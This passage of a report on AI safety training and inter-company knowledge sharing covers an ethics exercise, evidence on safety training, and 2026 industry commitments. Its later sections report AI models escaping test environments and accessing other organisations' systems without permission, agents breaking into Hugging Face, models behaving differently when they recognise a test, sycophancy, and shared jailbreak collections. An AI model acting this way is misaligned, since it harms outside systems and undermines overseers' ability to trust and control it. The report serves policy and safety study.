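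- At an airport, a passenger cannot open the boot, which contains a suitcase with his medication. The app shows the usual end-of-trip screen and the taxi drives off. The company classes the suitcase as a lost item, and he gets it back two days later.

After five minutes of silent reading, the group spends 30 minutes using the checklist to find issues and choosing the most serious. The trainer's guide highlights three: how the designers balanced passengers' preferences against safety, when and how remote staff intervene, and how the taxi responds to unusual events.

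Participants spend the next ten minutes linking issues to requirements. The guide puts remote intervention under human agency and oversight, and the response to unusual events under technical robustness and safety. It also lists transparency, because the app showed a normal screen after a failure and the company's software recorded the stuck boot as a hardware fault, when a person urgently needed what was inside.

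Participants then have 45 minutes to choose no more than eight measures from a portfolio of 119. The guide suggests eight. For oversight, it suggests built-in controls, the ability to override or reverse the system's decisions, and clear responsibility for supervision. For safety, it suggests a safety-first culture and safety measures throughout the design. The other three are clear communication about the service's purpose, explanations of the system's outputs, and explanations of its behaviour.

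These measures are broad, and an engineer would still have to turn them into a design. A more specific measure in the portfolio is for designers to set thresholds at which the system stops or calls a human. RoboCab's designers could have the taxi alert an operator as soon as it stops in an emergency zone, and keep it from leaving if the boot fails to open. Participants also have to say which measures would help in both incidents. Such thresholds would, but teaching the taxi to recognise an ambulance without a siren would help only at the hospital. Only two of the portfolio's 119 measures are about training people, and they cover content moderators and users, not engineers.

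The final task is to find a tension between requirements, such as the guide's example of human control against safety. The taxi went to the ambulance entrance because the passenger chose it. If the designers remove that choice, a patient who has just had surgery must walk around the corner in the rain. If they require an operator to approve every stop at the entrance, a slow reply could leave the taxi waiting in a bad place. Participants do not have to resolve the conflict, but they must say which requirement should come first and why.

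The reading and the first three tasks take up all 90 minutes. The guide suggests spending at least 15 minutes on tensions, the hardest task, but only if time remains, so a slow group may not reach it until the plenary discussion. The exercise also does not include safety engineering. Participants do not estimate how often a taxi would block an ambulance, set a maximum response time for operators, or test whether their measures work.

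### What trainers saw in the pilots

Prégent and Grinbaum report eleven pilot sessions with 432 participants between April and October 2026. Of these participants, 298 were students, including 250 engineering students who attended in ten groups of 25. Only one session, held in Serbia in June with 15 participants, was for working AI researchers and engineers. The remaining sessions were for members of research ethics committees, experts who review projects for the European Commission, and policymakers. The trainers relied on informal observation and feedback and did not measure what participants had learned, so the pilots are mainly useful for showing where people got stuck.

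Participants readily raised ethical questions as they read, but struggled to come up with measures to address them, so the trainers made linking each question to a requirement a separate task. Even then, groups often disagreed about which requirement an issue belonged under. Participants found tensions even harder to deal with, but managed better once they had chosen their measures and could see the drawbacks of each.

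Technical experts tended to spend most of their time on one striking technical problem. Participants who were reviewing a project usually wanted to adopt dozens of measures at once. The limit of eight measures forces them to set priorities.

Beginners often either argued that a system with any risk of bias should not be used at all or deferred to the most experienced person in the group. The trainers recommend asking these participants what would change their minds. Deference is a particular worry when people learn on the job, because the most experienced person may also be their boss. A shorter version for beginners has an hour of theory and no choice of measures.

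People's professions also influenced what they noticed first. Lawyers quickly focused on privacy and discrimination, while many engineers began with robustness and safety. Policymakers and people from civil society often started with discrimination and well-being. The trainers treat these differences as normal and advise against pushing for agreement. The differences are also a reason to train mixed groups, because a team of only engineers may miss what a lawyer would see at once.

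Participants may decide that a system should be restricted or abandoned if they explain why no measure would be enough. Recommending this is harder at work than in a classroom, as the engineer who objected to the flood insurance software found.

### Do checklists breed box-ticking?

Critics of ethics checklists argue that no fixed set of questions can replace judgement, because what matters depends on the setting. They also worry that people who have answered every question will assume they have met the requirement. For example, one question on the checklist is whether human supervisors can intervene in the system or override its outputs. RoboCab's designers could truthfully answer yes, and the taxi would still block the ambulance for two minutes.

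Prégent and Grinbaum reply that their checklist is meant only to help people who face a complicated project and do not know where to begin. They tell participants that it is incomplete, and expect them to adapt the questions and add their own. A surveillance camera, for instance, needs different measures in a prison, an airport and a school. Groups debate which issues are serious instead of working through every question, and a limit on how many measures they can choose prevents them from choosing them all.

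This is a good answer when a trainer makes people justify their choices, but it is less convincing when a team uses the checklist without one. A team with a deadline could answer all 21 questions without any discussion. Prégent and Grinbaum also leave to future work whether participants handle ethical issues better in the long run. One remedy would be to require evidence for each answer, as a safety case does. RoboCab's designers would then have to state how long an operator takes to respond and give evidence for that figure.

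## Does training change what practitioners do?

Prégent and Grinbaum did not measure learning in their 2026 pilots, so it is unclear whether an engineer who works through the RoboCab exercise goes on to build a safer taxi. Evaluators of training can measure four outcomes. Satisfaction is whether participants liked a course and found it useful. Knowledge is what they can newly explain or do after it. Behaviour is how they then work, for example whether they check a new model for leakage. Accidents are the harm the training is supposed to prevent.

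Robson, Stephenson and colleagues (2011), in *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training*, assume that training first changes what workers know and believe, then how they behave, and eventually how many of them get hurt. Some of the effect can disappear at each step, so a good result on one outcome does not guarantee a good result on the next. Later outcomes are also harder to measure. A trainer can collect feedback forms in two minutes, but accidents are rare, and it can take years to count enough of them.

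### What researchers have measured in AI

Most of the evidence on AI practitioners is self-reported. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed were controlled experiments. Self-reports are weaker evidence of knowledge than tests, because people misjudge what they know. For example, the data scientists who misread interpretability charts presumably thought they understood them.

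There is a little evidence on behaviour. Deng and colleagues cite Voria and others, who found that fairness testing had become a habit for some developers, especially at companies that supported learning and the use of fairness toolkits. This is consistent with training working, but companies that support learning probably also give their staff time to run the tests, which could explain the habit too.

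To link training to accidents, a researcher would need to know which teams had taken a course and what later went wrong with their products. MATS and BlueDot Impact publish job statistics, but these do not measure any of the four outcomes.

Researchers have run larger and better controlled studies of other groups, including software developers, farmers, surgical teams and office staff. These groups' work differs from building ML systems, so the results are only a rough guide.

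### Teaching ethics

The experiment closest to AI tested a code of ethics rather than a course. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, publishes the code as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 situations, many based on questions that developers had posted online, and for each picked one of two actions or said they were unsure.

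The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions for either students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which diesel cars ran software that cut their pollution only when it detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 were willing to build software like this, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

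With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. It could reliably detect one only if the code changed the share of professionals making a given choice by more than 25 percentage points. The control group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so McNamara and colleagues were comparing the code with a general reminder. They recorded what participants said they would do, which may differ from what they do at work. Reading a code involves no practice or discussion, so the result is stronger evidence against handing out documents than against courses.

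In the same experiment, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when the researchers asked whether they had recognised any news stories. None of them was willing to build the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, but students who follow such news may also differ in other ways. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so nobody knows whether it would influence experienced developers too. Still, including real failures takes a teacher little effort, and news of other companies' accidents seems to have had a similar effect on the crane engineers whom Widder and colleagues describe.

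Full courses have better measured results. A 2017 meta-analysis pooled 66 studies of ethics instruction for scientists, covering 106 courses and 10,069 participants. Participants benefited considerably overall, and courses had improved over the previous decade. However, participants can do better on an exercise at the end of a course without behaving differently in the laboratory. A separate 2017 review of business ethics training found serious problems with many of the measures evaluators used.

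*Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* reports that the intervention did not work as intended and, if anything, seemed to encourage people to rationalise what they were doing. The paper also cites evidence that ethics training can make people overconfident about handling problems. An overconfident ML engineer could be worse than an ignorant one, because someone who feels out of their depth may ask for help.

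### Safer habits without fewer injuries

The evidence on workplace safety training is much stronger. Robson and colleagues found 22 trials, published between 1996 and 2007, that randomly assigned workers or workplaces to training and measured them before and after. The training covered hazards such as heavy lifting, pesticides and infected blood. To compare the trials, they calculated a standardised mean difference, *d*, which is the gap between the trained and untrained groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. A *d* of zero means training made no difference.

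The median effect on behaviour was large (*d* = 1.09). If behaviour follows a bell curve, the average trained worker does better than about 86% of untrained workers. The median effect on injuries, illnesses and symptoms was practically zero (*d* = −0.04).

The same gap appears within individual trials. In one, Danish care home staff whose jobs kept their hands wet learned to protect their skin. Their habits improved by 0.42, but their skin improved by only 0.05. In another, Danish farmers had a half-day safety inspection and a one-day course where they met farmers who had been injured. They behaved more safely afterwards, but the effect on injuries over six months was only 0.06.

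Robson and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence of an effect on health, which doesn't rule one out. Only five trials of adequate quality measured health, and six months may be too short to see a change in something as rare as a farm injury. Most of the courses in the 22 trials were also brief. Of the 34 whose length was known, 23 were a single session. The finding on behaviour also rests on only a handful of trials, three of them about office ergonomics, and in some of them workers reported their own behaviour.

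Burke and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in a 2006 review. They combined 95 studies and sorted the training by how actively people took part, from lectures and leaflets to hands-on practice. According to *Development and Initial Validation of the Safety Training Engagement Scale (STE-S)*, they found that the most engaging methods were about three times as effective as the least engaging and did more to reduce accidents and illness.

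Both reviews found that training improves behaviour. They disagree about injuries, probably in part because Burke and colleagues included studies without a control group. Employers may introduce training after an unusually bad year, and injuries would then tend to fall even without the training. Robson and colleagues note that when Burke's team considered only studies with a comparison group, the average effect on health was a modest 0.25, and only the most engaging training had any effect.

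Surveys have a similar problem. *Impact of personal protective equipment in preventing occupational injuries* pools six studies and finds that the odds of injury were 1.81 times as high for workers without safety training. But these studies surveyed workers only once, and an employer that pays for training may also buy better equipment, which could explain some of the difference. The randomised trials are more reliable on this question.

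In the Institute for Work & Health's *Training promotes safer practices*, Robson explains that safer habits may not lead to fewer injuries because workplaces are complex systems, and changing one part of them rarely has a large impact. For example, a farmer who drives more carefully may still have an old tractor with no roll bar.

A review by Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022), *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, supports this explanation. It covered 100 studies of many kinds of prevention, though fewer than half had a control group. Engineering controls, such as machine guards, reduced injuries most, especially when workers did not have to decide whether to use them. Safety training was ineffective on its own, though Dyreborg and colleagues stress that it still has an essential role.

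The AI equivalent of a machine guard might be a release system that blocks a model until it passes a test for leakage. Engineers would then not have to remember to run the test. Companies would still need training, because somebody has to know enough to write a good test and to understand why nobody should switch it off.

### Two programmes for hospital staff

Training may have saved lives at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which adapted a method from aviation for its surgical teams. According to Infection Control Today, clinicians learned to challenge each other when they noticed a risk. They also learned to hold a checklist-guided briefing before each operation and a debriefing afterwards.

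*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 hospitals that had received medical team training with 34 that had not. The sample covered 182,409 procedures, according to Cardiovascular Business. Annual surgical mortality fell by 18% at the trained hospitals and by 7% at the others, according to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. If mortality at the trained hospitals would otherwise also have fallen by 7%, the training reduced it by about 12%.

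That is far from certain, because the hospitals did not receive the training in random order. Paddock, writing in Medical News Today, points out that those with the greatest need may have gone first. They would also have had the most room to improve without any help. The programme also changed the work by introducing briefings and checklists, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from what people learned.

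Training against phishing had a much weaker effect. Phishing e-mails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers run an annual security course and send fake phishing e-mails, with a short lesson for anyone who falls for one. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested both kinds of training at a large healthcare organisation. In a randomised experiment, they sent ten rounds of fake e-mails to more than 19,500 employees over eight months.

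The researchers concluded that the training was of limited value. It reduced the rate at which employees fell for the e-mails by only 1.7%, as Witts reports in *Phishing Training Falls Short*. The wording of the e-mail mattered far more. According to HR Dive, only 1.8% of employees clicked a link to update their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked one about a supposed change to the holiday policy. The researchers recommended technical defences instead, including password managers that work only on the genuine website and so protect people who have not noticed the danger.

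This trial is much larger than any that Robson and colleagues reviewed, and random assignment makes it more convincing than the surgical study, but it covers only one employer. Phishing is also a deliberate attack, and a criminal can keep changing the e-mail until people click. Leakage does not adapt to what engineers have learned, so avoiding it may be easier to teach.

### What effective training has in common

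The surgical and phishing programmes differed in too many ways for a comparison to show which differences mattered. But across all these studies, practice, feedback, training whole teams and keeping training close to the real task seem to help.

The evidence that hands-on practice helps is mixed. Burke and colleagues favour hands-on methods, but they compared results across studies whose workers and hazards also differed. Robson and colleagues looked at trials that directly compared more and less engaging training, and found that the more engaging training had a median advantage of only 0.06 for behaviour. This figure came from three single-session trials, so practice may need repeating. In a German trial they describe, nursing students had seven sessions on skin care over three years, with practice and individual feedback, while others received a leaflet. The effect on skin problems was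 0.60, far larger than in the trials of shorter courses.

Feedback matters because people cannot correct a mistake they don't know about. Surgical teams debrief straight after an operation, but the developers of a model with leakage may see excellent test results and hear of no problem until an outsider checks the model, as happened with Epic's sepsis model. A course can provide feedback sooner by having engineers test a model with a hidden flaw and then showing them what they missed.

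Training is easier to apply when the whole team has received it. In a trained surgical team, everyone has been told to expect that a nurse may question a surgeon. An engineer whose colleagues have not taken the same course on leakage has to explain the problem to them before asking them to delay a launch. Dyreborg and colleagues found strong evidence that measures aimed at groups or organisations achieve more than those aimed at individuals.

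Staying close to the task means teaching people about a particular hazard in their own work. Dyreborg and colleagues found that the less effective programmes often tried to prevent every kind of injury through general safety training. For an AI team, a session on leakage would probably be most useful while it is choosing the inputs for its model.

Prégent and Grinbaum's training offers practice and feedback, but only in one session about a fictional product, RoboCab, and the participants may never work together again. A company could improve on this cheaply by using its own next product instead and inviting everyone who works on it, including the manager who sets the launch date.

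### An illustrative estimate

How many accidents could training prevent? The following numbers are invented, but they show how the answer depends on four things. Suppose an industry has 100 accidents a year. Known failures cause 60 of them, and a course cannot teach people about the rest. In half of those 60 cases, the person who could have caught the flaw has taken the course, which leaves 30. Of these people, 40% change how they work, which leaves 12. Half of them have the time and authority to act on what they find. Training therefore prevents 6 accidents out of 100:

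0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06

The table shows what happens if the industry makes one of the four perfect and leaves the others alone.

| Improvement | Accidents prevented per 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Known failures cause every accident | 10 |
| The course reaches everyone | 12 |
| Everyone who takes the course changes how they work | 15 |
| Everyone who finds a flaw can act on it | 12 |

The smallest factor limits the result most, so the industry would gain most here from better teaching. If the course were as ineffective as the phishing training and only 2% of people changed how they worked, it would prevent fewer than one accident in 100. If 40% changed how they worked but only 10% were allowed to act, training would prevent about one accident in 100, and even a perfect course that reached everyone would prevent only six in 100.

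The estimate also assumes that only one person could have caught each flaw. If each team has five people who could catch it, and each has a 20% chance of having taken the course and changed how they work (0.5 × 0.4), the chance that at least one of them has is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). If half of the teams can act, training now prevents 20 accidents instead of 6. In practice the gain would be smaller, because teammates tend to be busy at the same time and to overlook the same things. Permission is now the main limit, since even a perfect course could not prevent more than 30 accidents unless more teams were allowed to act.

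### A trial for AI teams

A trial could replace the invented numbers with measured ones and show whether practitioners mainly lack knowledge or power. Researchers would randomly assign whole teams to receive training, extra authority, both or neither, because colleagues pass on what they learn.

The training would cover known failures in the kind of product each team builds. Teams would practise on their own data, and a coach would return every few months, as in the surgical programme. Teams given authority would have protected time for testing and the right to postpone a release until they had fixed a serious flaw. Companies would have to honour this right in practice. Deng and colleagues describe companies in regulated fields such as finance and healthcare that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it.

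The researchers could use a form to measure satisfaction and a test to measure knowledge, giving the test before the course, just after it and six months later. To measure behaviour, they could plant known flaws, such as an input that would not be available when the model makes its prediction, in a copy of each team's system. They would count how many flaws the team found before its planned release date. Teams would agree to the exercise in advance without knowing when it would happen, and the flaws would never reach users. The people counting would not know which teams had received training.

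The trial would have to be large. If untrained teams found 40% of the planted flaws and trained teams found 55%, researchers would need about 136 teams for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes that each team faces four flaws and that results within a team are moderately similar (a correlation of 0.2). Testing whether training helps more when teams also have authority would take about four times as many teams, roughly 540, to detect a difference of the same size. Few companies have that many ML teams, so several companies would probably have to take part.

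Even 540 teams might have too few serious accidents for a comparison. The researchers could keep recording accidents and near misses for several years, but until then they would have to use flaws found before release as a stand-in for accidents. This calls for caution, because safer habits did not clearly lead to fewer injuries in the workplace trials. But a planted flaw is closer to an accident than a habit is, because a real flaw would have reached users if nobody had caught it.

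If trained teams found more flaws whether or not they had extra authority, lack of knowledge would be an obstacle that courses can remove. If extra authority helped but training did not, companies should spend their money on testing time instead of courses. If only the teams with both training and extra authority improved, a company that sends its engineers on a course should also let them delay a launch.

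## What safety knowledge do AI organisations share, and how?

A course on known failures can cover only those its teachers have heard about, and people inside a company are the first to discover many of them. Other organisations may learn of a failure because the company publishes an account, a journalist writes about it, an outside tester finds the same flaw elsewhere, an engineer changes jobs, or somebody passes on a warning in confidence. The most open channels reach anyone online but tend to leave out details that closed channels can share with a few companies.

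### What anyone can read

Research papers probably reach the widest audience. Any engineer who knows to look for the literature on leakage can find it. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, also publish system cards. These reports accompany a new model and describe its abilities, known risks and test results.

Some companies also publish accounts of their own mistakes, as OpenAI did after the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. In 2026, companies disclosed more serious incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

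Such accounts give other developers information about what can happen but less expertise, because the company chooses what to include and a full description of a weakness would also help attackers.

Free testing tools pass on some expertise. The UK government's AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, software for testing language models, so a start-up can run tests that more experienced people designed. The start-up still has to pick the right test and decide whether a bad score should delay its launch.

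Tests can also lose their value if everyone has them. If a developer trains a model on the questions in a public test, even by accident, the model will score well without being safer. Participants in a workshop described in Partnership on AI's *AI Safety in Practice* therefore wanted to keep some test questions private. This limits what can be shared openly, because the questions that measure safety best may be ones that developers have never seen.

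### The AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, because companies kept repeating each other's mistakes and had no shared record of them. He modelled it on aviation, where investigators systematically record and analyse what goes wrong. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and campaigners, helped at first. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which McGregor co-founded, now runs the database.

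Anyone can search the database, and its entries mostly describe what happened. In one, a camera system mistook the writing on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate. A team building a similar system can add printed clothing to its tests without knowing exactly why the first system failed. But the public reports behind an entry rarely explain the technical cause, so a reader with a more complicated product may learn that something can fail without learning how to fix it.

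The database has also been useful outside engineering. McGregor (2026) reports in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, based its common framework for reporting AI incidents partly on this work, and that other standards bodies followed.

McGregor is less satisfied with who contributes. Companies and governments were meant to collect and share incidents too, but after eight years this has mostly not happened. Companies understand the causes best, but a frank account of a harm could be used against them in court. Companies do collect complaints, bug reports and flagged flaws, which serve some of the same purposes, though they aren't called incidents. These records can improve a company's own products, but other companies seldom see them.

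### Learning by working together

Workshops let people ask questions that published reports leave unanswered. In October 2024, Partnership on AI and MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks, held an online workshop for practitioners and policy analysts on how to test general-purpose AI. Partnership on AI reports that participants wanted different tests for different kinds of company. A company that trains a model from scratch should test it immediately after training. One that adapts the model should test it again, because the changes can create new risks. One that builds the model into a product should keep testing as the model is updated.

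A single workshop mostly passes on information and advice. A working group that meets for months can pass on more expertise, since its members have to agree on how to do something. One such group, at MLCommons, is building a safety benchmark.

Outside evaluators carry expertise between companies that might never work together. METR, a research non-profit, has tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their users, has tested models from several developers. Evaluators usually have to keep a company's secrets, but they can reuse what they learn about testing. For example, if one company's model behaves differently when it seems to recognise a test, the evaluator can look for the same behaviour in other companies' models. How much evaluators learn depends on the access each company gives them.

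Companies have also tested each other's models. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some safeguards relaxed, and they published the results in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, and that every model it studied from either company except OpenAI's o3 was sycophantic to some degree. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models declined less often but made more mistakes.

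The exercise gave each company scores for its models and also showed it what its rival thought worth testing. Anthropic's tests covered sycophancy, which OpenAI's pre-release checks had not tracked when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. A rival's test might have given OpenAI the quantitative warning it lacked, but only if someone had run it before the release. The models in the exercise were already public, so users had probably encountered many of the flaws the tests found.

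A second company's tests help most when they catch flaws that the first company's tests miss. If each company's tests miss 30% of a model's serious flaws, and the misses are independent, 9% of the flaws get past both, but if both sets of tests miss the same flaws, the second set catches nothing new. The overlap is unknown, but researchers at the two companies read the same papers and often used to be colleagues, so their tests may miss some of the same flaws.

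Tacit knowledge probably moves between companies mainly when people change jobs. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team on controlling AI systems smarter than people, joined it in 2024. Recruits can bring their sense of which test results to distrust, even though they cannot bring confidential documents. Changing jobs is easier in California than in many places because its courts will not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

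Nobody directs this movement of staff to the organisations where it would prevent the most accidents. A researcher who leaves one frontier developer is more likely to join another than to join a hospital software company, which may know much less about how models fail but cannot pay as much.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The best-known confidential exchange runs through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in July 2023. Part of its job was to create a secure way for companies to share what they knew about risks. The sharing was modest at first; when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, for instance, the Forum made sure the right researchers at other companies heard about them.

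In March 2025 all the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to go further. By May 2026 the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. As Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out, the agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could undermine a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the data a model learns from.
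- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who might be responsible, what methods they use and what signs they leave behind.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological or nuclear weapons, mounting cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

If one member finds a type of prompt that gets past its safeguards, it can send examples to the others, who try them on their own models and strengthen any that fail. The others then don't have to discover the weakness themselves, or learn about it after an attacker has.

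The legal safeguards are meant to make companies willing to take part. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, and Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses. Most are defensive, such as detecting threats, repairing vulnerabilities, strengthening safeguards, monitoring for misuse and preparing for incidents. The rest are safety tests, safety research, internal safety policies and safer ways of developing models. A company that learns of a rival's surprising new capability could design a test for it, but should not use the information to make its own product more powerful.

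The Forum also says its arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with competition law, which restricts what rivals may tell each other. It has built a technical system for exchanging material securely and confidentially, but has given few details of how the system works.

#### What the members have exchanged

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had shared information in all three categories. According to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the information included security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and sharing it had supported members' efforts to make their models safer.

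The Forum also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. A question about how a disease spreads, for example, might come from a nursing student or from someone planning an attack. Unlike a list of jailbreaks, guidance on how a model should respond to such questions conveys some of its writers' judgement as well as information. According to the May brief, the Forum also brings together the teams who work on these problems, so members may pick up some tacit knowledge.

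Outsiders cannot check how well this works. In its public accounts of the agreement, the Forum does not say how many warnings members have exchanged, which companies sent them or whether any prevented harm. One member might be contributing almost everything. Members may also have held back their most embarrassing failures, or might soon have found and fixed the reported flaws without the warnings. The Forum represents the companies involved, so it has reason to describe the exchange favourably.

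The Forum could safely publish statistics about its members' warnings, though publishing the jailbreaks themselves would defeat the purpose. It could report how many warnings members sent in a year, how long a typical warning took to arrive and how many warnings led a recipient to change something.

#### How much it helps with accidents

The agreement mainly covers attacks rather than accidents, so Epic's mistake with its sepsis model would fall well outside it. Sycophancy could count as a flaw that affects a model's intended function, but it probably would not qualify either, because the Forum limits the exchange to the most serious and distinctive risks of frontier AI.

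Of the subjects the agreement covers, autonomous behaviour is the most relevant to preventing accidents. The agreement had covered it for more than a year when Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Forum, disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. This does not look like a success for sharing, but it is only weak evidence of failure, because the companies may have discovered the problem at about the same time and nobody outside the Forum knows whether one of them warned the others.

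Sharing knowledge might not have been enough to prevent the most prominent incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months earlier. If that is true, the company already had some of the relevant knowledge, and the obstacle was again getting it to act.

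### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum treats information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as separate activities, though people often use the first two terms to mean the same thing.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Continuously, often before any harm | After a defined event, by a deadline | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
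| Who takes part | Developers, researchers and governments | Usually a developer and an authority | The developer's own teams and others affected |
| Direction | Both ways | Usually from company to authority | Depends on the incident |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the harm and recovering |

Responding to a safety incident, reporting it and sharing information about it are separate activities, and a company could do any one of them well and neglect the others. If a model escapes from a test environment and starts probing another company's computers, the developer's staff respond by cutting off its access and working out what it touched. The developer reports the incident by notifying the government, if the law requires it. It shares information by explaining to other developers how the model got out, so that they can check their own test environments.

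California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027. Neither law requires a company to tell its competitors. California must publish an annual summary from 2027, but the summary will combine incidents and leave out companies' names. A developer whose model has a flaw that another company has already reported might therefore wait months for a description too general to use.

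Short deadlines also leave little time to explain an incident. Three days may be enough to establish that a model accessed a system it should not have, but not why it did, which is mostly what other developers need to know. The Forum therefore wants deadlines that leave time for analysis. A government could allow that time and still learn of incidents quickly by asking for a brief notice first and a full explanation later.

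The Forum thinks near misses are better suited to voluntary sharing. If the law made companies report every anomaly, officials would struggle to pick out the serious cases. Companies might also stop telling each other about minor problems if doing so created a duty to report them. These concerns are reasonable, but the Forum's members would have to file the reports, so they benefit from a narrow definition of what must be reported. That definition would also let them alone decide which near misses to share.

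The Frontier Model Forum keeps its own information exchange separate from official reporting. It said in slides for a May 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, that it is not involved in mandatory reports.

### New cooperation in autumn 2026

Frontier developers began to cooperate more openly in September 2026, amid public alarm about models that had hacked other companies' systems. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Lehane compared the collaboration to cooperation between airlines and did not think the companies needed an exemption from competition law.

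As part of this work, the companies planned a new standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. They had first wanted federal oversight but could not get enough support inside the Trump administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that they would go ahead without it and hoped to launch by early 2027.

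Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an authority that would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan (2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Common standards would help companies learn from each other, since incidents are easier to compare when companies record the same facts. But developers can learn from each other's incident reports only if they can read them, and it is not clear whether they could. The authority's enforcement powers are also undecided.

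李 describes further disagreements in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The planners had not settled whether the authority should test models itself or leave testing to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which some of them thought had too few resources. Some people in the industry feared the new rules would make it harder for competitors to enter the market. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, because companies and politicians sometimes create new bodies just to show that they are responding to public concern. The companies do not appear to have launched the authority by early December.

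#### The White House commitment

On 29 September the heads or other senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Under the commitment, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should monitor them for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an independent outsider to check them too, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process.

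Little of this involves sharing knowledge between companies. The exception is an agreement to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. These meetings could spread expertise if the engineers who run the controls attend. Outside auditors might also spread it if the same firms work for several developers.

The commitment has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. They also quote academics who doubted that companies would police themselves well or who wanted legal liability instead.

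The administration has since added some detail. Its AI task force formally adopted a charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It also told developers to report incidents of rogue behaviour, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Reporting an incident does not by itself share the information with other developers.

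In early December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that the companies should have internal safety teams and outside evaluators in place by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027. Nobody has said what will happen to a company that misses a deadline. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that all six companies are due to hire outside auditors by the end of December.

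#### The Paris declaration

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), signed on 9 November, deals more directly with sharing between companies. Its signatories, including nine governments, support promptly sharing information about serious incidents and early warning signs, including between AI companies. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their safety tests in a standard format and to create a public collection of testing methods. On incidents, however, they only "recognize the value" of better arrangements and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

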